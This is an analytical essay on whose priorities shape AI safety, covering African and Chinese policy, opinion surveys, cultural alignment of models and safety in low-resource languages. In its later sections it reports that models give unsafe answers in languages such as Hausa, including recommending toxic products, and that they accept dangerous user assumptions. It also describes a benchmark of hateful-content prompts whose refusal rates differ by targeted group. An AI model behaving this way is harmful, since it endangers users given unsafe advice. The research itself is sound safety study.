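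Segun and colleagues describe the strategies of both Chinese and American companies in Africa as something of a "digital land grab", and they do not regard China as a neutral alternative. Their examples of this land grab include Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. They also mention a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters through Huawei cameras, an accusation the Chinese government denied.

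WAICO also has a conflict of interest. It is supposed to match buyers of AI with suppliers, and its host country, China, is one of the largest suppliers. A Kenyan official might reasonably wonder whether WAICO would warn her about a faulty Chinese product. She might have the same concern about relying on an American agency that promotes American interests to warn her about faulty American products.

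A second source of help still gives smaller countries some bargaining power. Kenya could ask the International Network for a larger role in designing tests and point to WAICO in Shanghai as the alternative. That would strengthen the Kenyan government's position, but it might not help a Kenyan wrongly refused a loan by software. WAICO's stated respect for national sovereignty could even make it reluctant to criticise how a member government uses AI on its own citizens.

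The organisation is too new to have a record. An early test of its independence would be whether it publishes an unfavourable assessment of a Chinese system or its council passes a proposal that China opposes.

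## Whether location changes which AI risks get attention

Critics who want separate institutions assume that people outside the hubs would choose to work on different AI risks. Suppose a Kenyan researcher who studies unfair lending software moves to Berkeley, and two years later she is testing whether AI models can help people make weapons. Living in Berkeley may have changed her mind, but so could her new employer, her new funder, colleagues with different training or perhaps access to an unreleased model. She could have had most of these other things without leaving Nairobi.

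Why some AI risks get more attention than others matters because each possible cause has a different remedy. If funders determine what people study, a foundation could change the field's priorities by funding different work. If training does, a course might be enough. Institutions need people who live elsewhere only if living in a place, or coming from it, changes which dangers a person notices.

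### What African governments say about AI

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African countries and the African Union. They also assessed AI strategies from the African Union and, apparently, thirteen countries (the introduction mentions twelve, but the data section and results both list thirteen).

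They read each document in full and coded it by hand. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and level of detail on implementation and monitoring. They sorted the speeches into three types: "development champions," which are mainly about growth; "governance advocates," which emphasize ethics and regulation; and "strategic balancers," which combine the two.

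All thirteen national strategies got a high rating for development, and so did the speeches of every country except Morocco. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | National strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
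| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan also distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance, from "structural" ones, such as advanced systems that pursue harmful goals and the concentration of power in a few companies or states. They conclude that governments focus on proximate risks and say little about structural ones.

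Readers cannot check that conclusion against the ratings, which give one score for safety as a whole. The boundary between proximate and structural risks is also debatable. Iluobe and Selvan cite Kenya's strategy as an example of attention to proximate risks because it names data colonialism and the power of large platforms as problems, but their own definition of structural risk includes corporate power. The finding therefore looks better supported for advanced AI than for power concentration.

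Their standard of comparison also comes partly from the hubs. Their idea of structural risk draws on work by Bengio and others, and they thank people they met at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund much of the research on catastrophic risk. To some extent, then, the study measures how far African governments have adopted the hubs' concerns.

### Two readings of the African evidence

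Supporters of broader institutions can argue that a panel from London and California would probably give jobs and growth less weight than these governments do. Defenders of a small group can reply that governments that rarely mention advanced AI might neglect the worst dangers if they set the agenda. Both sides assume that the documents show what governments value.

Scarce resources are another possible explanation. A government with too few doctors and an unreliable power grid may treat AI safety as a luxury, even if its officials share the concerns of officials in London. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the answer, because disinformation and job losses are already affecting African countries. The ratings don't fit a simple resource explanation either. Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire are considerably richer per person than Rwanda and Ethiopia, yet their strategies rate low on safety,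 while those of the two poorer countries rate medium-high.

Company influence is a third possible cause. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that large technology firms help decide which issues policymakers prioritize. If this is the main cause, governments neglect safety partly because of their contact with companies from the hubs, rather than because they are far from the hubs.

Language may matter too. Of the six countries where English is an official language, five have strategies that rate medium or higher on safety. Of the other seven, only Ethiopia and Morocco do. English-speaking officials may read more of the safety literature, or the coding may have favoured documents in English. With only thirteen countries, the difference could also be due to chance.

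The study has no comparison group outside Africa, and Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. The United States has more frontier developers than any other country, but its government reportedly insisted on removing existential risk from the 2025 Paris summit statement. Being near the laboratories does not guarantee that a government will emphasize catastrophic risk. Even within Africa, Nigeria and Benin share a border but have strategies at opposite ends of the safety scale.

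### Differences between countries and within them

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and classify the harms described in 12,385 English-language news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of South African articles, 37.3% of American ones and 28.9% of Indian ones. On this measure, coverage in the two Global South countries differed more from each other than either did from American coverage.

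An outlet's politics mattered about as much as its country. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9% of Israeli articles and 15.5% of Indian ones, the highest and lowest national figures. In the United States, the share was 36.1% in right-wing outlets and 20.2% across the whole American sample. Right-wing outlets often complained of bias against conservatives, so the category covered quite different grievances. Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls, and the sample leaves out the press in other languages.

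Public opinion surveys also show large differences within countries. In 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025).

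The most and least worried countries are about 34 percentage points apart. The gap between age groups within Greece is larger, with 59% of people aged 50 and over mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. Opinions also change over time. A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults found 52% mainly concerned, up from 37% in 2021.

Other surveys find that people in poorer countries are more positive about AI. In 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to improve society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of 47 countries, found a similar divide. People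 in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate, even after the researchers controlled for age and education, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*.

These results are evidence against the assumption that people in poorer countries see more danger in AI than people in rich ones do. But a Nigerian can expect AI to help the economy and still want protection from faulty lending software. Brazil's ranking depends heavily on what a survey asks. It is among the most concerned countries in Pew's survey and among the most optimistic in Public First's. Optimism and worry can also rise together. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the global share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, while the share who feel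 nervous about them rose to 52%.

The dispute is about how to rank specific risks, but few of these surveys ask people to do that. In the Public First poll, the most common fears included job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* pools questions from several polls in ten countries and finds that about 62% agree with statements of concern about superintelligence and loss of control, and 49% with those about extinction or catastrophe. These figures are rough because the questions differ in wording, but they suggest that worry about catastrophe is not confined to specialists in Berkeley.

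### Surveys of experts

Official risk assessments usually rely on experts rather than the public. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) relays the criticism that most of these experts come from rich countries and may miss risks that arise elsewhere. The best available check on this criticism is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. Experts most often placed weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

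About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, but its concerns extended beyond dangerous models. Even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe within five years, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%. Environmental costs are also among the local concerns in Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, a series that includes an article on AI infrastructure and the Pacific islands. A mostly Western panel and a writer on the Pacific can therefore name the same broad risk, though the panel's rating doesn't show which islands would suffer or how.

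The main results of Saeri and colleagues do not compare regions. Their data is public, so others could make the comparison, but only about 57 of the experts came from outside Europe and North America. On the question about top concerns, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points between those 57 and the rest could easily be due to chance. For the severity ratings, experts judged only risks they knew well, and one risk had just 34 raters. If the regional mix was the same for that risk, only about seven of its raters came from outside Europe and North America.

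Smaller surveys have the same problem. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 91% of the 54 respondents were based in Europe or North America, and only about five were based elsewhere. No survey so far has enough experts from Africa, Latin America or South Asia to show whether their priorities differ.

### Similar lists in China and the West

China is a useful test case because it is far from San Francisco and London, has a different political system and builds its own frontier models. If distance from the hubs greatly changed priorities, Chinese safety researchers should list noticeably different risks.

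American and Chinese developers list very similar risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that companies typically monitor two to four types of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with frontier safety policies, nine of them American-owned and none Chinese. In China, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models for seven risks. The laboratory published an updated analysis under the same title in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, from the second version of the laboratory's framework for models that anyone can download.

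| Source | Main risks listed |
|---|---|
| Companies' safety frameworks, mostly American | Some or all of: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory tests, 2025 | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory red lines, second version | Hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation, loss of control |
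| China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, second version, 2025 | Information content, labour-market effects, weapons misuse, loss of control |

The Canadian company Cohere differs more from its American peers than the Shanghai laboratory does. It explicitly rejects radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk that AI systems will act autonomously or copy themselves. Cohere mainly sells AI to businesses, which may explain its list of risks better than its location in Toronto does.

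The last row of the table shows a similar effect inside China. A national standards body wrote that framework, which lists a broader range of risks than the laboratory does. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes new attention to labour markets and weapons alongside the Communist Party's long-standing concern with what AI systems say. The first version already mentioned data centres' electricity use and students who lose creativity by relying on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The lists differ because testing frontier models and writing national standards are different jobs. The framework's focus on what AI systems say, however, does reflect location, because it follows from China's political system.

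### Agreement in Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers more evidence of agreement. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in April 2025 to set priorities for technical safety research. They called for better ways to assess dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and for field tests of AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy. They also prioritized designing trustworthy systems and monitoring them after release.

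This agreement partly reflects how the organisers wrote the text. They drafted it from existing research agendas, including those of the British AI safety institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and then asked participants for comments. Three of the eight experts on the planning committee worked in the United States, two in Canada, two in China and one in Singapore.

The Chinese frameworks are not independent of this process either. Brian Tse, who co-wrote the framework for downloadable models, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory both sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The Carnegie Endowment sees CnAISDA, the Chinese safety body, as evidence that foreign ideas about AI safety can take hold in a different political system. Agreement across countries about which risks matter may therefore reflect the spread of shared ideas, and does not show that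 experts in each country would have reached the same conclusions independently.

Researchers in Beijing or Shanghai can share the hubs' priorities when they work on frontier models and read the same literature. That weakens the claim that location alone determines priorities. The evidence applies much less to places with no frontier developers, where researchers may have neither the models nor the contacts.

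Events also seem to change priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists child safety and mental health as policy areas alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. It cites both a sharp rise in AI-generated sexual abuse material and the involvement of chatbots in suicides. The number of countries represented rose only from 11 to 13, so new members are unlikely to explain the change.

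### Does worry about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics of the hubs claim that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is already harming. If so, the hubs' priorities would leave everyone else worse off.

The evidence mostly suggests that drawing the public's attention to existential risk does not reduce concern about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The review notes that the experiment does not show how a focus on existential risk affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

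*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates each step of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. For legislation, the steps are that politicians focus on future AI, that talk of existential risk caused this focus, and that the focus could distract them from current harms. The paper finds the claim largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown while discussion of existential risk increased.

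Funding for catastrophic risk can displace funding for present harms even when both grow. Suppose a foundation's spending on present harms rises from $100 million to $150 million, but would have reached $180 million if the foundation had not opened a programme on catastrophic risk. The new programme has diverted $30 million from present harms. To detect this, researchers need to estimate what the foundation would have spent without the programme.

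Publications have the same gap. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that safety made up only about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, using a definition that includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Fairness work and other safety work could therefore each have gained far more share from the remaining 98% of AI research than from each other. The narrower count of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences leaves out most fairness research. Classifying the fairness papers in the same collection would show whether their share fell as safety's rose, although a fall could have other causes.

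Displacement could matter most in funding, where the evidence is weakest. If the donors behind Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder acknowledged most often in safety papers, would otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets, its grants took nothing from research on biased algorithms. Displacement is more plausible where resources are fixed. If an institute assigns ten of its twelve evaluators to weapons and hacking, it has two left for medical advice and lending software, regardless of which risks concern the public.

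### A study that could separate the causes

Assigning researchers to locations by lottery would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of location from everything that comes with it. A fellowship programme could recruit 200 early-career researchers from a range of countries who are willing and legally able to work in either London or Nairobi. It would send half to each city by lottery for a year, with the same employer, equivalent pay, the same remote mentors and the same access to models. In a second lottery, it would assign half the fellows in each city an unrestricted grant and the other half a grant from a funder that openly prioritises catastrophic risk.

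The fellows would say how much money they would spend on each of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues used, with no fixed total. They would answer before they left, at the end of the year, and two years later. Judges who did not know where a fellow had worked, or on which grant, would also classify the projects each fellow had chosen. The projects would be the better measure, because people's answers may not match what they do.

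Differences between nationalities before departure would show how strongly fellows' origins are associated with their priorities. Later differences between the London and Nairobi groups would show the effect of place, and those between fellows on the two types of grant would show the effect of funding. If the share of money that fellows gave to deployment risks had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 100 fellows in each city would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference between the cities. Testing whether funding matters more in one city than in the other would require many more fellows.

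The fellowship could also assign its courses at random, so that some fellows began with catastrophic risk and others with audits of systems already in use. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar method with single texts, randomly assigning AI experts to read one of four. These included one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of advanced AI and a magazine article that did not discuss those dangers.

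Testing the displacement claim requires financial records rather than volunteers. Researchers could collect ten years of grant records from several dozen foundations and governments, and compare funders that opened a programme on catastrophic AI risk with similar ones that did not. If spending on present harms had grown at the same rate in both groups beforehand, then slowed only among funders with the new programme, that would be good evidence of displacement. If it kept growing at the same rate in both groups, critics would still have reason to ask for more money for present harms, but they could not blame the catastrophic-risk programmes for the shortage.

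## Whose values and languages AI alignment covers

Even if safety researchers everywhere agreed on which risks to study, they would still have to decide how a model should behave when its users disagree. Suppose a woman in Kano, in northern Nigeria, asks a chatbot whether to keep her job after she marries, and her husband's family wants her to stop working. Whether the chatbot tells her that the decision is hers, urges her to respect the family's wishes, or only explains her options, its answer favours somebody's values.

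### Where values enter a model

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, from which it picks up opinions along with grammar and facts. At this stage, the text affects the model's opinions more than where the researchers live. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined a model from their own company, Anthropic, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. That model had learned mostly from English text, and a company in Nairobi that used the same text would probably get a model with similar opinions.

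Developers then hire people to rate the model's answers, and train it to give the kind of answers raters prefer. Anthropic's raters were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Who does the rating is mainly a matter of company policy, since a company could hire raters in Kano or Jakarta without moving any researchers. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of this training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model shared. But because the ratings came from the same kind of people throughout, this finding doesn't show what effect different raters would have had.

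Companies also write rules for their models. Anthropic trained its model on a short list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others meant to encourage perspectives from outside the United States. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. The company revises it partly in response to public feedback, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. A small staff drafts the rules and can overrule everyone else, so where that staff is located could matter. Its power comes from working for the company, however, so a safety researcher at a Berkeley non-profit has little more say over the Model Spec than one in Lagos.

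Where safety researchers are based probably matters most for safety tests, which affect the faults developers notice and fix. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were entirely in English. Someone who has never lived in northern Nigeria is unlikely to test whether a model knows which products in a Kano market are poisonous, though a Hausa speaker in London might.

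### How researchers measure cultural fit

Researchers usually give a model questions from international opinion surveys and compare its answers with those of people in each country. Durmus and colleagues collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew and the World Values Survey into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it.

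Their score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are. Suppose the model's answers split 80/20 between yes and no, and a country's split 40/60:

1. Average the two splits, which gives 60/40.
2. Measure how far each split is from that average, using base-2 logarithms. For the model, 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.132. For the country, 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.117.
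3. Average those two results (about 0.125) and take the square root, which gives a distance of about 0.35.
4. Subtract the distance from one, which gives a score of about 0.65.

Identical splits score 1, and splits with no overlap score 0. Durmus and colleagues do not specify a base for the logarithms, and natural logarithms would raise the score in this example to 0.71. Changing the base multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it cannot change which country comes closest, but it does make scores from different studies hard to compare.

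On average, the model's answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but even the closest country can be a poor match. When the researchers asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity score would be about 0.55 for the Americans and 0.22 for the Russians. Despite the higher American score, the model would badly understate how divided Americans are.

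Asking how a Russian would answer brought the model's answers closer to Russian opinion overall, but sometimes produced a caricature. The model gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view that only about 31% of Russians held. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to the opinions of speakers of those languages.

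In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) similarly found that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to those of people there for 71–81% of countries.

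### What newer studies add

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the OpenAI study with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They placed each model on a map with two axes, survival to self-expression values and traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four from Chinese companies, all landed on the self-expression side.

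The Chinese model Yi-6B was almost exactly at the average position that Tao and colleagues had reported for OpenAI's models, and closer to it than GPT-4o was. Three sizes of another Chinese model, Qwen2.5, differed from one another by up to 4.6 units on the traditional–secular axis. A developer's country is therefore a poor guide to its model's position. This fits the idea that training text matters more than location, although the study did not compare the models' training text.

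The models' positions are unstable. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation from repeating the question to the variation from rewording the instructions, then divided the total by the spread among the models' average answers. This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning the noise was larger than the differences researchers want to measure.

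However, the ratio uses the spread among models, not the distance between models and countries. If every model averages about 8 on a question and a country averages 2, noise of 1.2 points is small compared with the gap of about 6. The result is a good reason to distrust rankings of which model is most Western, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models lean Western as a group.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better instructions help by putting 101 questions to four larger models for 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how far each kind of instruction moved the models' answers towards the matching survey results, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. Negative numbers mean the answers moved away.

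| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone barely helped, and it made three of the models slightly worse. Offering a chatbot in Hindi or Arabic evidently does not give it the opinions of people who speak those languages. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, but the gaps started at about 0.31 to 0.37, and even the best result closed only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with a whole population. If a country is evenly split on a yes-or-no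 question, either answer is half the scale away.

Survey questions also differ from requests for advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten personal dilemmas, including one very like the Kano woman's. On a five-point scale from family-centred to individualist, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would predict. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. By topic, it was largest for arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage. The models were more deferential about challenging a manager at work than the surveys predicted.

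Japan was the exception among the ten countries. The models gave Japanese users more group-oriented advice than the survey answers warranted, perhaps because the training text contains an outdated picture of Japan. Developers who try to adapt a model to local culture could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size. Two other AI models scored the advice, and their scores agreed only moderately. The benchmark was also indirect. For example, Jeripity Venkata compared advice on arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce, but someone can accept divorce and still favour arranged marriages.

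### Asking the public how models should behave

Most of these surveys record what people believe, which may differ from how they want an AI model to behave. A man who disapproves of divorce might still want a chatbot to tell a beaten wife about her legal protections. In three projects, people answered more direct questions about models' behaviour.

PRISM, a 2024 project led by Hannah Rose Kirk at Oxford, had people talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four replies to each of several sensitive prompts. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of a model it had told to apply the Model Spec.

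| Project | Participants | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Researchers got a public dataset | No developer had to use it |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic trained a test model on the public's principles, and later added one on disability rights to its real rules | Anthropic kept control of the rules |
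| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI adopted some proposed changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept |

OpenAI reports that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% probably counts pairs of replies, in which case random rankings would have agreed half the time.

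An average can also hide differences between countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, so the other 18 countries averaged about 37 people each. If Americans had agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the overall figure would still have been 80%. Participants also had to read English, which excluded many people most likely to use a model in another language.

OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants to approve the final proposals and that changes to the highest-ranking rules are less likely to succeed. Its reviewers also had to consider things that participants never saw, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation, and that is a reasonable ground for overruling a survey. But participants could not contest the decision, and a company that can overrule a survey learns about the public from it without becoming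 answerable to the public.

### Safety in low-resource languages

The UN Scientific Panel's example of antibiotics translated as insecticides, which Orembo cited, involves Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The machine translation also confused smallpox with syphilis and gonorrhoea with diabetes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*. These errors occurred because the system was not proficient enough in the language. Nobody had tried to misuse it, and better rules about values would not have helped.

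Safety training can also fail in a model that understands a language fairly well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in low-resource languages than in English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies. They attribute the problem to too little training text, too few ratings from native speakers, weak transfer of safety training between languages, and tests that overlook local culture. In one of the studies, a model responding in Hausa recommended toxic local products as if they were safe.

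*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests why safety training transfers poorly across languages. It compared the patterns inside models as they processed harmful requests. Within a language, literal translations and versions adapted to local culture produced similar patterns, but neither connected strongly to the patterns associated with harm in English. The evidence is correlational, so it does not prove that the weak connection causes the unsafe answers.

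Translated tests are cheap to produce, but they mostly measure whether a model recognises American or European dangers in another language. Many tests also count only refusals. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that this misses cases where a model accepts a user's dangerous assumption. If a mother asks in Dagbani how much of a poisonous remedy to give her child, she means no harm, so there is no malicious request to refuse. A safe model has to know that the remedy is poisonous and tell her so.

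The attempted remedies fall into two broad groups that depend on local researchers to different degrees. Some teams collect local data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a safety filter for Singapore whose performance fell when its developers added literally translated training data. Other teams adjust a model's internals so that its English safeguards carry over to other languages. Researchers anywhere can do this, and it may work well for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as help with weapons. But this method cannot teach a model which products in a Kano market are poisonous if the model never learned that in any language.

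Translation is useful for some safety work. For most low-resource languages, translating a message into English before checking it for abuse worked better than checking the original with a multilingual filter. In Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. So a small local team that can check translation quality may achieve more than a large company that translates everything automatically.

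Teaching a model another language can weaken its existing safeguards, even when the training text is harmless. A group in Accra that teaches a model Dagbani would therefore need to repeat the safety tests, including the English ones.

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) give an unusually frank account of how their team at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing did the safety training for a small model built from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese. Three attempts to use direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, failed. In one, the training score became perfect while the model's answers stayed the same. The team succeeded with a set of safety examples in the style of a Japanese dataset, which they refined over three rounds. They also found that automated scoring of safety tests can fail silently. The method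 that worked came from Tokyo rather than California, although teams can adopt a published method regardless of where it was developed.

### Unequal protection within one language

Another Brazilian project, MiJaBench, tested whether models protect different groups equally. For *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) wrote 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese to get models to produce hateful content about 16 minority groups, then measured how often each of 14 models refused. Within a single model, the refusal rate varied by as much as 42% depending on the group.

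| Group | English: difference from average refusal rate (points) | Portuguese: difference from average refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The order is similar in both languages, but the gap between the best- and worst-protected groups is less than half as large in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues think the models absorbed the priorities of American public debate, in which racism gets more attention than hatred of disabled people. This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The prompts in the two languages also came from different source material, which could partly explain the narrower gap in Portuguese.

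Larger models often had larger gaps in refusal rates between groups. The smallest Qwen model refused only 2% of the prompts, so its rates could differ little between groups. A 32-billion-parameter version refused 16% overall, but 31% when the target was Black people and 7–8% when it was people with disabilities. These models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

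The team also used direct preference optimization, the method that failed for Menezes and colleagues, to train a small Llama model to refuse more of these requests. The training data left out every example about Native Americans, but the refusal rate for prompts about this group still rose from 32% to 73%, so the model seems to have learned something general about hatred. The study included no harmless prompts, however, so the model may also have begun to refuse ordinary questions about Native American history.

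MiJaBench is weaker evidence that location matters than its Brazilian origin suggests. The Portuguese part covers elderly people and immigrants, whom the English part leaves out. But the weak protection of disabled people appears in English too, and a team in Berkeley could have found it by breaking down the results by group. Anthropic's American participants had already supported a principle on disability rights.

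### Local values, a shared minimum or user choice

Supporters of local values object that a few companies now set the default behavior of models used in almost every country. If these models give individualist advice in places where most people put family first, they could gradually make cultures more alike without anyone agreeing to it. Durmus and colleagues raise this concern, though they do not say how closely models should match local opinion.

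Matching local opinion can harm minorities, because majorities sometimes oppress them. If 90% of people in a country say that homosexuality is never justified, a model with a perfect GlobalOpinionQA score on that question would give the same answer 90% of the time, even to a gay teenager asking whether something was wrong with him. In Uganda, where a 2023 law allows the death penalty for some same-sex acts, a model that followed local opinion could put its users in danger.

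The Kano case is a less extreme example of the same problem. Nigerian survey averages include women who want to keep working, and a woman who asks for advice may well be one of them. The models differed most from local opinion on women's careers and marriage, so some of what looks like cultural bias in the measurements is also support for women's independence. A developer that closed the whole gap between the models and local opinion would remove that support along with the bias.

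A shared minimum would protect people from the worst demands of local majorities. The usual candidate is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Although most of Africa was under colonial rule when the UN adopted it in 1948, nearly every African state has since ratified the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which protects many of the same rights, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as merely Western. A minimum also leaves much undecided, which is a harder problem. For example, it supports the Kano woman's right to choose without settling what she should choose or how a chatbot should discuss the choice.

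User choice would leave such questions to the person asking. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promises customisation within guardrails against real harm. But many people never change the default settings, and OpenAI calls defaults powerful. The person who chooses the settings may also not be the person who needs advice. A husband may control the family's only phone, or a ministry may set up the chatbot that a district uses.

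Users can also get advice fitted to their country without requesting it. In Jeripity Venkata's study, all three models gave more family-centred advice when users named their country. The Kano woman might mention Nigeria only to ask about employment law there, and get different advice about her marriage as well.

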